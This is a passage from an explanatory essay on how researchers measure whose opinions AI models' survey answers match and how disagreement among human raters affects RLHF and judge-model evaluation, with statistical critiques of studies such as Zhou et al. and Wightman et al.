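*PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark of how people judge potential harm from AI, found that models adapted to individuals' ratings consistently did better than models adapted to average ratings. This is evidence that individual differences contain useful information. Choosing examples similar to the case being judged also helped when models had only 10 or 20 examples of a person's ratings, but it made no consistent difference with averaged ratings. Averaging may have removed the information that makes similar examples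 useful.

Mitchell Gordon, one of the researchers behind both OpenAI studies, has worked on an alternative to a single average. *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts how individual people would judge an online comment and lets its operator choose the mix of people on a "jury". In a field test, the juries that participants chose changed 14% of the decisions made by a standard classifier, mostly on contentious subjects. Choosing the jury is still a value judgement, but other people can see and challenge it.

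OpenAI has suggested that future work could define several sets of default behaviour for people with different values. That could help for settings that have little effect on anyone but the user, such as tone. It would help much less in deciding whether a chatbot should produce targeted political persuasion, because people who object to it would still be affected by other people's settings.

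## World opinion surveys: ranking countries by their closeness to a model

Researchers can also reverse OpenAI's survey by having a model answer questions that people have already answered. They order countries by how closely the model's answers match those of the people who live there, then compare that order with another, such as the countries' order by wealth. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) did this for five models in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* and found that all five models' answers were closer to those of people in democratic countries. Tau measures only whether closeness follows a trait such as democracy or wealth, not how close the model's answers are to those of any country's people.

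### Five models and 66 countries

"WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and describes the societies that supply most participants in psychological research. Zhou and colleagues tested whether models are also skewed towards these societies by putting questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, BLOOM and Qwen. Between 2017 and 2022, the survey asked people in 66 countries and territories about subjects such as trust, religion, politics and migration.

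For each country, Zhou and colleagues had the model answer each question as many times as there were human respondents. They compared the share of the model's answers and of people's answers that each option received, using Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is highest when the two sets of shares are identical. A country's score is its average similarity over all questions. GPT-3.5, for example, answered that it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan.

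The study then ranked the countries by similarity and by each WEIRD trait, and compared the rankings using tau-b.

| Trait | Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | BLOOM | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | Political scientist Samuel Huntington's classification | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Educated | Average years of schooling | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Industrialised | UN index of industrial performance | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
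| Rich | National income per person | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Democratic | Freedom House political rights score | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Zhou and colleagues report significance but no confidence intervals. They define the p-value as the share of bootstrap samples (random redraws of the same countries) with a tau at least as extreme as the original. The tau values from ordinary redraws scatter around the original, so about half of them would be at least as large however strong the relationship was. The p-value is valid only if the researchers first broke the link between the two rankings, for instance by shuffling one, and they do not mention doing so.

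A simpler check is to compare tau with its distribution by chance. If the rankings were unrelated, tau for 66 countries would have a standard deviation of 0.08, so it must reach about 0.17 to be significant. All five values for democracy are well above this, but those for wealth and industrialisation are close to or below it. For democracy, the 95% interval runs from 0.28 to 0.55 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.14 to 0.44 for BLOOM (author's calculations, treating countries as independent).

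Zhou and colleagues describe BLOOM as significantly less WEIRD than every other model on the Western and rich traits. But on the rich trait, BLOOM's tau is 0.15 and GPT-4's is 0.16, a difference of roughly 11 of the 2,145 pairs of countries. They used t-tests for these comparisons, and if the tests compared bootstrap samples, drawing more samples would eventually make any difference significant.

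The Western row has a different scale from the others. Each country is either Western or not, so most pairs tie on this trait and tau-b cannot reach 1. If 14 of the 66 countries count as Western, the maximum is 0.58. GPT-3.5's tau of 0.28 then means that the Western country was closer to the model in 74% of pairs with one Western and one non-Western country. Its tau of 0.42 for democracy corresponds to 71% of pairs, so the two relationships are about equally strong (author's calculations).

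### A high tau without a close match

Suppose three models have the following similarity scores with four countries.

| Country, richest first | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Tau with wealth | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Model X is close to all four countries and Model Y is far from all of them, but both have a tau of 1. Model Z closely matches only the richest country and has a tau of 0. Zhou and colleagues interpret a tau of 1 as a predominant focus on WEIRD populations and a tau of 0 as a more balanced representation. Neither interpretation is reliable, since Model X is a counterexample to the first and Model Z to the second.

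The study also plots each country's distance from the model against a combined WEIRD score, with a slope of −0.91 for GPT-3.5 and −0.66 for BLOOM. Because the researchers rescaled the distances to put the closest country at 0 and the farthest at 1, only the original similarity scores can show how close the model comes to any country.

Even those scores partly measure how much people within a country agree with each other. A model that always gives the same answer will score as more similar to a country where 91% of people give that answer than to one where 60% do, even though most people agree with the model in both.

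### What changes with the number of countries

The number of countries ranked affects how much tau varies by chance. With 30 countries, its standard deviation under chance is 0.13, so a tau of 0.2 would no longer be significant. Zhou and colleagues point out that tau does not depend on the number of countries, but this is true only of its range and its chance average.

Tau also depends on which countries are included. Suppose a model is closer to every one of 33 rich countries than to any of 33 poor ones, but wealth is unrelated to closeness within either group. Tau would be about 0.51 for all 66 countries and about 0 for the 33 rich ones alone (author's calculation).

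The researchers compare the models with earlier findings about where participants in computing research come from. They conclude that papers at ICWSM, a conference on social media research, were more WEIRD than GPT-3.5. But their figures show a higher tau for GPT-3.5 on democracy (0.42 against 0.32) and equal taus on the Western trait. Equal taus would also not mean equal bias, because a country's share of research participants is a different quantity from its similarity to a model.

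### Neighbouring countries are not separate evidence

The threshold of 0.17 assumes that each country is an independent observation, but countries share languages, religions and histories. The survey covers 12 Spanish-speaking countries, and it counts Great Britain and Northern Ireland separately. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) used the same survey and found that people's answers in Jordan, Libya and Egypt were very similar. A model that is far from one of these countries will probably be far from the other two, and all three score low on political rights. Including all three therefore adds little evidence that closeness follows democracy beyond what one of them would provide.

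In an extreme case, the 66 countries might be 22 sets of three identical ones. The standard deviation of tau would then be 0.15 instead of 0.08, and tau would have to reach 0.30 to be significant. GPT-3.5's result for democracy would be significant, but none of the results for education, industrialisation or wealth would be (author's calculations). Redrawing countries one at a time also treats them as independent, so it does not solve the problem.

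Adding more observations doesn't necessarily help either. MathWorld describes a 2026 proof by Xie and Zhu about random walks, series in which each value is the previous one plus a random step. As two unrelated random walks get longer, the standard deviation of tau settles at about 0.33 instead of shrinking towards zero, so the ordinary test becomes almost certain to report a relationship.

Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, measured how often similarities between nations lead to false positives in studies of countries. They simulated data for 236 nations with no real relationship between the variables, so an accurate test would find a significant relationship 5% of the time. Ordinary regressions found one in up to 77% of cases when nearby nations were very similar, and in up to 36%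 when nations with related languages were very similar. Comparing countries only within continents still gave a false positive rate of 35% when nearby nations were very similar. Models that estimated the similarity of each pair of nations from their distance and languages did better overall. When Claessens and colleagues reanalysed 12 published correlations with such models, six were compatible with no association.

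Their simulations used regression, but the usual test for tau makes the same assumption. Zhou and colleagues did not correct for dependence between countries. The link with democracy is the strongest in absolute terms, so it is the most likely to remain after a correction, while the weak links with wealth and industrialisation might well disappear. The traits also overlap, since many democratic countries are rich and well educated, so the five positive taus are not separate findings.

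### Comparing a model with the world average

Some survey questions make little sense for a model. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how often the police or military interfere in people's private lives in the neighbourhood, and it answered "not at all". Liu and colleagues removed questions that require life experience, a nationality or factual knowledge, which left 144 questions about opinions.

Each of eight models estimated what percentage of people would choose each option, rather than choosing an answer itself. The score is 1 when the estimate matches a country's results exactly, and it falls according to how far answers would have to move along the scale to make the two match. Confusing "agree" with "strongly agree" therefore lowers the score less than confusing it with "strongly disagree".

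GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1's scores ranged from 0.786 for Egypt to 0.897 for the United States. For comparison, Liu and colleagues calculated how well the average distribution of answers across all countries matched each country's own. For most countries, this average was a better match than DeepSeek-R1's estimate.

The baseline can change which countries seem to be favoured. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia were among the countries closest to DeepSeek-R1, but the world average was even closer to them than the model was. Their opinions are probably just easy to match because they are near the middle. The model matched opinion in the United States about as well as the world average did, but it was much worse than the average for Egypt, Libya and Myanmar.

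The world average is a demanding standard because averaging cancels out many national peculiarities. Most individual countries' opinions would probably also predict those of other countries less well than the average does. Variation in a model's shortfall from country to country is therefore better evidence of a tilt than the shortfall itself.

The ranking also depends on the language of the prompt. When Liu and colleagues used Chinese instead of English, DeepSeek-R1's score for China rose from 0.817 to 0.850, an increase equal to more than a quarter of the gap between Egypt and the United States. Shuffling the answer options had much less effect, and the old and new country scores had a correlation of at least 0.97 for every model. A ranking based on English prompts may therefore be stable when the options are shuffled but still poorly represent what people who use other languages would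 see.

### Differences between people in the same country

A tau between countries' similarity to a model and their wealth can't show whether the model is closer to rich people, because each country's score combines its rich and poor residents. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) instead compares ten models with 50,116 individuals who took part in the European Social Survey in 2023 and 2024, in 29 European countries and Israel. The researchers asked each model each question 20 times in English, took its most common answer, and measured the distance between that answer and each person's. A person's score is the average distance over the 45 questions that every model answered.

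The mean score ranged from 0.581 for GPT-5.5 to 0.745 for Claude Opus 4.7. The higher score does not show that Opus 4.7 shares more of Europeans' values, because a model can score higher by choosing middle answers. If people's answers were spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always chose 3 would score 0.76, and one that always chose 1 would score 0.60 (author's calculation using the study's formula). Wightman and colleagues found that some models favour middle answers, and they caution that a model's overall score means little. When they varied the models' answers and the set of questions, the differences between groups were much more stable than the overall scores.

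| Groups compared, higher score first | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

Scores also rose with education and were lower for unemployed and more religious people. People living on farms or in the countryside had higher scores than people in big cities, so the results don't all fit the idea that the model sides with an urban elite.

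The comparisons in the table pool all the countries, so the religious gap partly reflects where Protestants and Muslims live. To separate the influence of religion from that of country, Wightman and colleagues reweighted the data to give each country a similar mix of ages, incomes, religions and other characteristics. The differences between countries hardly changed. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.025 to 0.024.

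Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model, and 15 personal characteristics together explained a similar amount. Combined, they explained between 28% and 43%, so both matter, but most of the variation between people remained unexplained.

For most of the models, country explained much less on 21 questions about personal priorities, such as wealth, tradition and adventure, than on the full set. The full set also covers public issues, such as climate policy and trust in institutions, where national politics and media may have more influence on people's answers.

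People in different countries overlap a great deal in how close they are to the model, and a ranking of country averages doesn't show this. If country explains 20% of the variation in closeness, and two countries' averages differ by one standard deviation of the country averages, a random person from the higher-ranked country would be closer to the model than a random person from the other only 64% of the time. For Sweden and Bulgaria, the highest- and lowest-ranked countries, the figure would be about 90% (author's calculations, assuming roughly normal scores).

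### Whose views do the models reflect?

Together, the three studies are reasonable evidence that models' survey answers resemble some people's more than others'. The models tend to match people in Western and democratic countries most closely and, within Europe, people who are better off, better educated and less religious. The agreement between the studies is more convincing than any single tau because they used two surveys, three measures of similarity and mostly different models. The finding is still relative, so it does not make a model a good substitute for a survey, even in the countries it matches best.

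Training text that overrepresents some groups could cause this pattern, and so could developers training models to support certain principles. Wightman and colleagues point out that some of their questions concern gender equality and the rights of gay people, and that most models either refuse to answer these or support equal rights. This could explain part of the gap between religious and non-religious people.

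Matching more countries equally well might therefore mean giving up some of those principles. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM judge whether the five models' answers violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The violation rate ranged from 11.9% for GPT-4 to 15.6% for BLOOM, and the researchers concluded that less WEIRD models carried a greater risk. The evidence for a general trend is weak. Ordering the models by their average tau on the five traits gives a tau of 0.6 between being less WEIRD and having a higher violation rate, but with five models the p-value is 0.23 (author's calculation). Three of the models also judged their own answers.

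The dilemma remains even if the trend is not real. BLOOM and Llama-3 both gave answers agreeing that a man who cannot father children is not a real man, a view more common in some countries than in others. Such an answer can bring a model closer to a country's average while moving it further from the views of many people there.

Being close to people's opinions on a survey also differs from giving them the answers they want. When OpenAI had people rank answers about eating beef, half put first the answer that left the decision to the reader. A model that replied that way might not match anyone's own opinion on beef.

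## Human feedback data: what low agreement can mean

When ten people rank four chatbot answers at random, Kendall's W averages 0.10. If five people rank them A, B, C, D and the other five rank them D, C, B, A, every answer has a rank sum of 25 and W is 0. That is lower than random rankings usually produce, even though the members of each half agree perfectly with one another.

An uneven split is easier to mistake for randomness. If seven people choose the first order and three choose the second, W is 0.16, which is not significant and corresponds to a mean rho of only 0.07 (author's calculation). But the rhos between individuals differ from those expected by chance: they are all 1 or −1 in the split panel, whereas two random orders of four items match or reverse each other exactly only one time in 12.

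Developers also train chatbots on such judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's ratings of answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model rates highly. If they averaged the ranks of the panel that split five to five, the second model would learn that all four answers are equally good, although none of the ten people believes this.

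### Four causes and their checks

| Cause of low agreement | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Careless or unstable answers | Someone rates the same answer 20 one week and 80 the next | Ask the same question again |
| Items of nearly equal merit | Two summaries are equally good, but people must choose one | Allow ties |
| Groups with opposed values | Some people want a chatbot to take sides on politics, and others want it to stay neutral | Compare agreement within groups with agreement between groups |
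| Unclear instructions | "Helpful" means informative to one person and comforting to another | Clarify the criteria and see whether agreement rises |

Having people rate the same answer twice can show how much of the disagreement between them comes from instability in each person's ratings. Suppose the average squared difference is 200 between two ratings of an answer by the same person and 800 between ratings of it by two different people. Instability then accounts for a quarter of the disagreement, and lasting differences between people account for the rest. The repeat ratings must come long enough after the first that people don't remember what they gave.

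People who change their answers when asked again aren't always careless. Someone with a slight preference for A over B, who would choose A on 75% of occasions, gives the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time (author's calculation). A good test includes some easy questions, because careless people contradict themselves on those too, while people with slight preferences do so mainly on close questions.

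The third check needs groups defined in advance, with several people in each.

Unclear instructions are the hardest cause of low agreement to detect, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will still rate the same items consistently when they are repeated. Clarifying the criteria and collecting new ratings should reduce disagreement that comes from different readings, but leave most disagreement about values. The Thai examiners' dispute over three essays seems worth checking this way, since the grading rules did not cover the omission they disagreed about.

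### People who contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, for example, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

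Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in two sets of ratings used in AI research. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers, and in PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts are on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers found cases where the same person rated two very similar items, and called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

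By this standard, 20% of 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The PluriHarms figure is misleading because the study predicted that people would rate one prompt as more harmful in four of its seven pairs of prompts. On the three pairs with equivalent prompts, 29% of paired ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

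The study also reports that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the overall inconsistency rate of 20%, unless a few people supplied most of the consistent pairs or the median leaves out people who were never inconsistent.

The researchers then examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone had scored the same reply from the same model twice, with the scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to people having no real preference, 14 to preferences formed on the spot, four to confusion about the task, and one to a genuine but unsettled view. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

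These counts depend on how the researchers interpreted each case, and they cover only ratings that had already failed a consistency test. People with stable preferences would not be in the sample, so the single genuine case does not show how common genuine preferences are.

### What happens when researchers drop inconsistent raters

In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

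The flips show that the choice of raters matters, but not that the new verdicts are better. If most raters consider most of the prompts harmful, part of the link between consistency and severity could come from the scale. Someone who scores every prompt between 95 and 100 cannot be inconsistent by more than five points, even without reading the prompts. Dropping inconsistent raters would then favour severe raters over careful ones.

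Some flips would also occur if researchers dropped people at random, especially from small panels. In a panel of five that splits three to two, dropping two people at random reverses the majority 30% of the time (author's calculation). The 18.6% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what percentage would flip after a random cut of the same size.

Ghafouri and colleagues tested some other explanations. Inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole cause. Demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the difference between raters, which suggests that removing inconsistent people would not mainly exclude one demographic group, though it would still remove many of the more permissive raters. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency leads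 to better models.

### Several acceptable answers

Even careful and consistent people can appear to disagree if a question has more than one good answer. A Malaysian asked when the country became independent could reasonably say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that picking a single winner discards answers that most people would also accept.

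The researchers wrote prompts about value-laden situations, based on recurring topics in Malaysian online discussions, and had three models answer each one. Three of 20 Malaysian participants assessed each set of answers, marking each answer as acceptable or not. They could accept any number of the three. The final data covered 107 prompts and 963 verdicts.

On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to at least two of the three participants. Chua and colleagues call the acceptable answers that a single-winner rule would discard "hidden consensus".

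Unrelated verdicts would produce about the same figure, so the 79% is not evidence of consensus. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers, or 65%. If each participant had accepted answers at random at that rate, at least two of three would have accepted a given answer 72% of the time, and at least two answers would have reached that majority on 80% of prompts. The actual figures were 72% and 79%. Based on the published counts, kappa between two participants was somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3, so they agreed only weakly about which answers were acceptable (author's calculations).

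The study has better evidence for the narrower point that a forced choice can hide a participant's acceptance of more than one answer. In 70% of cases, a participant accepted at least two of the three answers. Some may simply have been lenient, but participants' written reasons show that they could see different merits in different answers. On a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted an answer with practical corporate advice, and two of them also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and private-sector habits.

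Forcing a winner can also exaggerate the differences between answers. Under the single-winner rule, answer A won 57 prompts, B won 36 and C won 14, although participants accepted B slightly more often than A overall (220 times against 212). Chua and colleagues present this as a distortion caused by choosing one winner. But the top answers were tied on 44 prompts, and software that breaks ties in favour of the first answer listed would give A this kind of lead.

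### How a forced choice can select the wrong judge

A forced choice can also make a good judge model look bad if people and the model both consider two answers reasonable but choose different ones. Suppose a company wants a judge model to find toxic comments. People consider 60 of 100 comments harmless, 10 toxic and 30 arguable, meaning either verdict would be reasonable. When they have to choose, they call the arguable comments "not toxic".

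| | People | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable verdicts on the 30 arguable comments | Both | Both | Only "not toxic" |
| Forced verdict on those comments | Not toxic | Toxic | Not toxic |
| Agreement with people on all 100, forced choice | | 70% | 100% |
| Agreement with people on all 100, every reasonable verdict | | 100% | 70% |

Both judges match people on the other 70 comments. The company would select Y if it used a forced-choice test. But if it wanted to remove every comment that could reasonably be called toxic, Y would miss 30 of the 40, and X would find them all.

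Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied this problem with 11 rating tasks and nine models. Judges chosen by the usual forced-choice measures did up to 31% worse than judges chosen by comparing all the ratings that people and models considered reasonable. In an earlier version of the study, which used eight models, Mistral Small was the best judge in the toxicity example but ranked seventh on the forced-choice measure.

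The size of this effect in practice is uncertain because the human data in the comparison are partly simulated. The datasets recorded only one choice per person, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed how often someone who chose one option would also have accepted the other. They tried a range of rates based on the models' own behaviour. For the fluency of summaries, for example, the models' estimated rates ran from 0.10 to 0.53. The judges chosen using the standard measures got worse as the assumed human rate rose.

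Guerdan and colleagues also prove that forced choices alone are not enough to determine which ratings people consider reasonable. If half of a panel calls a comment toxic, half the people may be sure that it is and the other half sure that it isn't. Or everyone may agree that both verdicts are reasonable and choose between them arbitrarily. The votes are the same in both cases, even though the panel is divided only in the first.

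The simplest solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both verdicts are reasonable. Researchers can also ask raters to tick every verdict that could apply. If they already have a large set of forced choices, they can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use that sample to correct the rest. In the simulations, a sample of 100 items worked nearly as well as collecting both kinds of rating for every item.

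### Is disagreement error or information?

Disagreement is easiest to dismiss as error when a question has a right answer, or when the same person rates the same greeting both 10 and 100. In those cases, collecting more ratings can reduce the error. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) describes a project called ChaosNLI, in which 100 people relabelled selected items from two language datasets. The new majority differed from the original on 25% of the items from one dataset and 32% from the other, so a small panel's verdict on a difficult item can depend heavily on who is on the panel. A company that must block or allow a prompt also needs a single decision, however divided people are.

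But random error would not make disagreement follow the boundaries between groups. In a 2024 survey of young Malaysians cited by Chua and colleagues, 49% supported special privileges for Bumiputera, an official category that includes Malays and other indigenous peoples, and 48% preferred equal treatment. Among Malays, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of respondents in East Malaysia preferred equal treatment.

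Error and real differences can also occur together. The AI safety researchers disagreed partly because they misread proposals and partly because they had different priorities.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the causes of low agreement need different remedies, in response to the suggestion that a sufficiently detailed statistical model could handle them all, for instance by estimating how reliable each rater is. Giving less weight to an unreliable rater makes sense if the person is guessing, but it doesn't fix an ambiguous instruction. It could also do harm if the model classifies a consistent minority as unreliable because its members often disagree with the majority.

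Keeping the individual ratings is the safer default, because researchers can calculate an average from them later but can't recover the two halves of the divided panel from an average.

### Predicting the spread of answers

A judge model can also predict the share of people who will give each answer, instead of choosing one answer. The simplest measure of its accuracy is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual shares.

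Suppose 50% of people want a city to expand car-free streets, 30% want the expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change. A model predicts 70%, 20% and 10%. The differences are 20, 10 and 10 points, and the distance is half their sum, or 0.20. A fifth of the predicted answers would have to change to match people's. A model that always chose the first option would match the most popular answer but have a distance of 0.50.

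Even a perfect prediction will not have a distance of zero if only a few people rate each item. If 70% of a population would say yes, a correct prediction of 70% will differ from the share of yes answers among three randomly chosen people by 0.21 on average. With 100 people, the average difference falls to 0.04 (author's calculations).

Language models can supply such predictions through the probabilities they assign to each possible answer. *Beyond Hard Labels (2026)* tests whether these probabilities can help researchers who have few human labels. In all six comparisons, the probabilities were closer to people's votes than the models' single answers were. This is an easy standard to meet, because if 70% of people say yes, any prediction between 40% and 100% has a smaller total variation distance from their votes than a prediction of exactly 100%.

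Lyu and colleagues ran a harder test, and the models did poorly before any correction. They compared four small open models with individual human ratings on up to 14 benchmarks, using a version of Jensen–Shannon distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 0.83 for distributions with no overlap. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.565, and the other three averaged between 0.490 and 0.555. For comparison, a judge that put all its probability on an answer that only a third of people gave would have a distance of 0.56 (author's calculation).

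Lyu and colleagues then used individual people's ratings to train a small correction to the models' internal processing. This reduced Qwen2.5-7B's distance to 0.352, about the same as for a model that puts all its probability on an answer that 68% of people gave (author's calculation). A method by Steindl and colleagues (2026), which adjusts only the model's output, reached 0.396 at best in the same tests. Retraining the model, as proposed in *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge (2025)*, did slightly better than the internal correction, at 0.338, but required adjusting about 88 times as many parameters.

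Learning the spread also improved rank agreement. Qwen2.5-7B's average rho with people's mean scores rose from 0.449 to 0.579, although Lyu and colleagues had not trained it for rank agreement. On two of the benchmarks, combining the corrected predictions with human ratings for 10% of the items improved the precision of estimates of overall opinion as much as collecting 38% to 39% more human ratings would have. The uncorrected predictions added little or made the estimates worse.

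These results do not show how well the best current models would do, because all four models were small and already dated when the study appeared. The correction also transferred poorly between benchmarks, so developers would need new human ratings for each kind of judgement.

A model can match the overall split in people's answers and still misrepresent each group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' answers still predicts the correct 50 to 50 split, so its total variation distance is 0 overall but 0.6 within each group. Researchers can detect this error only if they know which group each person belongs to and have enough ratings from each group.

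A model trained to match the spread of people's answers will also learn to reproduce their mistakes. If one person in ten answers a yes-or-no question at random, a prompt that everyone else considers harmful will still get about 5% "no" votes. A model that predicted the votes perfectly would include that 5%, even if nobody who read the prompt thought it was harmless.
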